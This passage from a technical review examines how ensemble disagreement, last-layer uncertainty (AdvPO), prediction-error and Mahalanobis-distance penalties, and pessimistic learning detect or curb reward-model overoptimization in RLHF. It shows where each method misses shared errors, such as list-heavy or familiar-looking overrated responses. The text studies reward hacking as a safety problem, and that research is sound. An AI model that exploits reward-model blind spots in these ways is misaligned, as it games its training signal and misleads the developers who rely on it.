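Quality and shared error have both cancelled, so the spread depends only on member-specific error. Afrin and Shihab work out the consequences for an ensemble of J members whose errors c and u_j are all independent. If disagreement means the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, then

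expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

The table applies these formulas to two ensembles of five.

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean score's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared error | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Only member-specific error | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

Members of the second ensemble disagree ten times as much, yet their mean score has less than half the error variance. Low disagreement is therefore poor evidence that an ensemble is accurate.

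The deductions also matter only if the spread differs between responses. If the u's are standard normal for every response, the minimum of five scores is on average 1.16 below the mean, and a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts 0.4 on average. Neither deduction changes which response scores highest, except by chance.

If the members' errors are normal with constant spread, disagreement does not predict even member-specific error, because the variance of a normal sample is independent of its mean. Best-of-n sampling on the mean score will favor responses that the ensemble overrates, but the members will disagree about those responses no more than about any others.

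Disagreement can be useful if the size of the errors varies between responses and if responses with large shared errors also tend to have large member-specific errors. Part of this condition seems to hold in practice, since Coste and colleagues saw the variance between scores rise about 2.5-fold during PPO. Even when the whole condition holds, disagreement doesn't show the direction of the error, because it is just as high when the ensemble underrates a response as when it overrates one.

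### Why scores alone cannot expose a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no clever statistic can get around this limit. Take any function h that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

(quality + h) + (error_j − h) = quality + error_j

Every score stays the same, and so does anything calculated from the scores, including their mean, minimum and variance. The errors still average zero because h does. But the true quality of the responses is different.

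Suppose every member scores response C at 6 and response A at 2. The table shows two possible sets of true scores. Setting h = −3 for C and h = +3 for A changes the first set into the second.

| Response | Every member's score | Quality, case 1 | Error, case 1 | Quality, case 2 | Error, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | −3 |

C is better in the first case and A in the second, but the scores fit both equally well. To tell the cases apart, developers need either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about where shared errors occur.

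Developers can need a lot of outside evidence to get a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a reliable upper limit for an ensemble's error variance on GSM8K. With pairs of answers to 80 problems, their typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, which made the limit useless. They calculated that they would need around 100,000 pairs to bring the allowance down to the size of the estimate. Developers can need much less evidence if they only want to improve training. Rentschler and Roberts kept accuracy stable by including the true answer in 10% of their evaluation prompts.

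### How closely disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test on language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned ensembles of reward models, mostly with 417 million parameters per member, on human comparisons of summaries. All members started from the same pretrained model, but each had its own randomly initialized final layer and learned from a random half of the comparisons.

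Their first experiment used disagreement to decide which comparisons to label. If disagreement shows what the models have yet to learn, labelling the comparisons they disagree on most should teach them more than labelling random ones. The researchers repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and labelled only the one that looked most informative, until they had 4,096 labels. Over five training seeds, choosing the comparison with the most disagreement did not do significantly better than choosing at random. Two other selection rules also failed to beat random choice.

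This result could also arise if all the comparisons were about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment to measure the link between disagreement and error directly. They trained one model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, and it rose modestly with more members and larger models.

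Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They noted that a comparable method had reduced the number of labels needed on about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks tested. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separately pretrained reward models disagree more, but that does not necessarily make their disagreement a better guide to error.

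The 2022 experiments used small models and ordinary summaries, so they don't show how disagreement behaves on the responses of a heavily optimized policy. Afrin and Shihab came closer to policy training in a pilot that used disagreement to choose preference data for DPO and an outside model to judge the resulting policies. With only three training seeds, they found no reliable benefit but could not rule one out.

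*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four current ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small networks that read the output of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added throughout a language model
- a DPO-trained policy that randomly switches off some of its internal signals, so that repeated evaluations differ
- a single linear output layer with a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in its weights

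Each method gives an interval for every score. The study calls a verdict confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. Its main measure rewards confident right verdicts and penalizes confident wrong ones, which is a sensible test because members that share an error tend to produce confident wrong verdicts. The researchers trained on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and evaluated on RewardBench.

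The linear layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on one of the datasets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen improved considerably when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs to score responses. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the study attributes to their greater overconfidence.

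The study excluded reinforcement learning to evaluate the uncertainty estimates on their own. A method that identifies doubtful verdicts on RewardBench may still assign low uncertainty to wrong verdicts on the responses that PPO finds.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Another approach penalizes responses that differ from familiar ones. It requires only one reward model, and it can lower the score of a response that every member of an ensemble would overrate. It depends on overrated responses looking unusual.

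Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive such a penalty from the last layer of a reward model. The earlier layers turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding e. The last layer multiplies these numbers by learned weights φ and adds up the results to get the score. The uncertainty of the score is

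uncertainty = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

M = λI + the sum of e eᵀ over all responses in the preference data

Here b sets the width of the confidence interval, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that makes M invertible. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, λ is 1, and the data contain 100 responses with the embedding (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). M then has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of b√(1/101), about 0.10b, while one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b√(1/2), about 0.71b.

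Their training method, AdvPO, applies this uncertainty to the policy as a whole. It looks for the plausible weights that make the policy's responses look worst relative to a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. If g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, the policy's worst-case advantage is

φ · g − b × √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

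Training maximizes this quantity, minus the usual KL penalty. In the example, suppose half the policy's responses lie at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1), and the reference responses lie at (1, 0). The reward for each of the policy's responses is uncertain by 0.71b, but AdvPO applies no penalty because g is zero. A wrong weight on the second number would overrate half the responses and underrate the other half by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing every response separately.

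The AdvPO paper reports tests on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. In a synthetic setup with known true rewards, AdvPO's uncertainty estimate rose with the gap between the reward model's scores and the true ones. The paper also reports that AdvPO produced better policies than ordinary PPO or earlier uncertainty penalties, in evaluations that combined human and automatic judgments.

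The formula misses two sources of shared error. First, M contains the embeddings in the preference data but not the labels. If annotators always wrongly preferred a common kind of response, more examples of it would make the reward model look more certain. Second, the theory assumes an infinitely wide network, and its error bound includes a constant for the part of the true reward that no weights on the embeddings can represent. Zhang and colleagues drop this constant when they compare responses, so the formula leaves out errors from misspecification.

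### Penalties for unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a technique that reinforcement learning uses for exploration. An exploring agent can train a network to predict some fixed feature of each state and seek out states where the prediction fails, because those are likely to be new. Yu and colleagues use the same prediction error as a penalty:

adjusted score = reward-model score − λ × squared prediction error

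The predictor learns to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on ordinary responses from the language model. Training it requires prompts but no preference labels. Its error should be small for typical responses and larger for unusual ones.

They tested the penalty with best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

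| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best result at any n | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, n = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, n = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On all three benchmarks, the reward model alone did worse with 512 samples (about 5.2 nats of optimization) than it did with fewer. With the penalty, the drop from the best result was 1.5 points instead of almost 8 on GSM8K, 2.3 instead of 3.0 on MATH-500, and 7.5 instead of 15.6 on BigBench-Hard.

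The last row shows that on GSM8K, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked almost as well as using the penalized score. On the other benchmarks it worked better, so there the reward model's score made the selection worse even with the penalty. Unusual responses were often wrong in this experiment, but a stronger reward model might leave far fewer errors for the penalty to correct.

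The choice of features also mattered. On GSM8K with 512 samples, the best mixture of score and penalty reached 81.0% when the predictor imitated the reward model and 74.9% when it imitated a random network.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure unfamiliarity as distance. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short code. Training encourages the code to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. The researchers then compare the code z of each new response with the codes of responses from the starting policy, which have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

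squared distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

During PPO, Miao and colleagues penalize responses whose codes lie far from the mean. They use the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if ordinary responses vary little in that direction. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this penalty lets the policy choose unlikely words as long as the code stays near the mean.

Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a warning signal, flagging a response when at most 1% of ordinary responses would lie farther out. They can calculate this cutoff because the squared distance follows a known distribution if the codes are normally distributed. For a code of two numbers, the cutoff for the squared distance would be 9.2. If the numbers are uncorrelated, a response two standard deviations from the mean on both would have a squared distance of 8 and pass. A response three standard deviations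 from the mean on the first number and one on the second would have a squared distance of 10 and be flagged.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that responses exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers. But they used GPT-4 to identify these responses, so any exploit that GPT-4 missed would have counted as normal. The test is therefore least informative about errors that the reward model and GPT-4 share.

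### Shared errors on familiar-looking text

All these penalties can catch some shared errors that disagreement misses. In the earlier example, where two reward models both overrated a 100-word summary, the variance penalty removed only 0.18 of a 6.6-point gain. The summary's unusual length could still produce a large distance or a large prediction error, and a penalty on either could outweigh the gain.

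The lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed are harder to catch. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, so no single list looks unusual, even when the policy writes them half the time. AdvPO compares averages, so it would penalize the change, but only slightly. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for lists and 0 for everything else, and the data contain 100,000 responses, 8,000 of them lists. If 8% of the reference responses are also lists and the policy's share rises to 50%, this part of g is 0.42. If we ignore the other numbers in the embedding and set λ to 1, the penalty is 0.42/√8,001 × b, or about 0.005b.

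There is even less to detect in Yue and Vance's questions about the capitals of former states, because both the correct answers that the judges rejected and the refusals that replaced them were short and ordinary.

InfoRM's compression does not solve this problem either. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, length helps predict their preferences, so training rewards keeping it in the code. Typicality also cannot separate a right answer from a common mistake, since the most typical response was wrong for 88% of the problems on MATH-500.

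Afrin and Shihab's argument also applies to these penalties. Changing the true quality of familiar responses by h doesn't change their text or the models' internal signals, so every embedding, prediction error and distance stays the same. The penalties rely on the assumption that overrated responses look unfamiliar, rather than on outside evidence. They miss the error when an overrated response looks familiar, and they also lower the reward of unusual good responses.

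### A problem that the minimum cannot solve

Pessimism can fail even with a complete set of plausible reward functions. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a setting where every response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). A learner sees labelled responses to some prompts and must then pick a good response to a new prompt from a set of candidates. The pessimistic learner considers every reward function that both fits the training labels and assigns a reward of 1 to at least one candidate. It then gives each candidate the lowest reward that any of these functions assigns to it.

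This works in one of their examples. Suppose the responses to each prompt have a fixed order, and the good ones run from the first up to a cutoff that differs between prompts. For a new prompt, the candidates are the second and third responses, and at least one is good. The second must then be good, so its minimum reward across the remaining reward functions is 1. The third's minimum is 0 because it may lie beyond the cutoff. The pessimistic learner correctly picks the second without knowing the cutoff.

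In another example, every prompt has two possible responses, Y and Z. For one prompt, unknown to the learner, Z is good and Y may be good or bad. For every other prompt, Y is good and Z may be good or bad. When a new prompt arrives, only Y is good under some reward functions that fit the data, and only Z is good under others. The minimum reward across these functions is therefore 0 for both responses, so the pessimistic learner has no basis for picking a good one. Picking Y for every new prompt would be wrong at most once.

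Hanneke and colleagues solve such problems with a tournament. Their method learns to compare two responses, compares every pair of candidates, and returns the candidate with the most wins. Suppose there are three good and seven bad candidates, and the learned comparison is right whenever exactly one response in a pair is good. Each good response wins at least seven comparisons. A bad response can win at most six, against the other bad responses, so the winner must be good.

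The pool also has to contain a good response. If 10% of the language model's responses are good, a pool of 37 has about a 98% chance of containing at least one.

This result concerns a minimum over infinitely many reward functions, not over five trained models. An ordinary ensemble would have the same problem only if some member treated the new prompt as the exception. Still, the construction shows that more complete pessimism is not always safer, because considering every reward function that fits the data can remove the information needed to choose.

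### More conservative training before optimization

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in a later stage. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three settings of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on GSM8K problems, using the mean score of three reward models as the reward, and measured its accuracy separately.

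Their measure of damage starts from the gap

gap = (current reward-model score / size of initial score) − (current accuracy / initial accuracy)

They added up the gap over training, counting it only when it was positive. The table gives the totals and the average disagreement between the reward models, measured as a standard deviation.

| β in DPO | Reward-hacking damage | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
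| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage rises with β, but the evidence is weak. The experiment gives no error bars and compares only three conditions, whose results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The second stage also had a KL penalty whose strength depended on β, so the versions differed in more than their DPO training.

The damage measure itself is doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy had grown more, relative to its starting value, than the reward-model score had. In the version with the lowest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million. An initial accuracy of zero could produce such a value, because the formula adds only about one ten-millionth to the denominator. Dividing by the initial reward-model score is also questionable, because that score's zero point is arbitrary.

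Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes the policy's responses less varied and easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But their measure of variety, the entropy of the policy's word choices, was almost the same at all three settings, between about 0.81 and 0.82. They also argue mathematically that entropy falls as β rises, but the derivation in their appendix shows that it rises or stays the same.

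The policies trained on the reward models' mean score, so the experiment did not test the ensemble minimum or an uncertainty penalty. Before the second stage, responses from the most conservative version were closest to the reward models' training data, at a distance of about 0.163 compared with 0.175 for the least conservative. Yet the reward models disagreed most about these responses. A penalty for disagreement would therefore have ranked the policies in the opposite order from a penalty for distance from that data.
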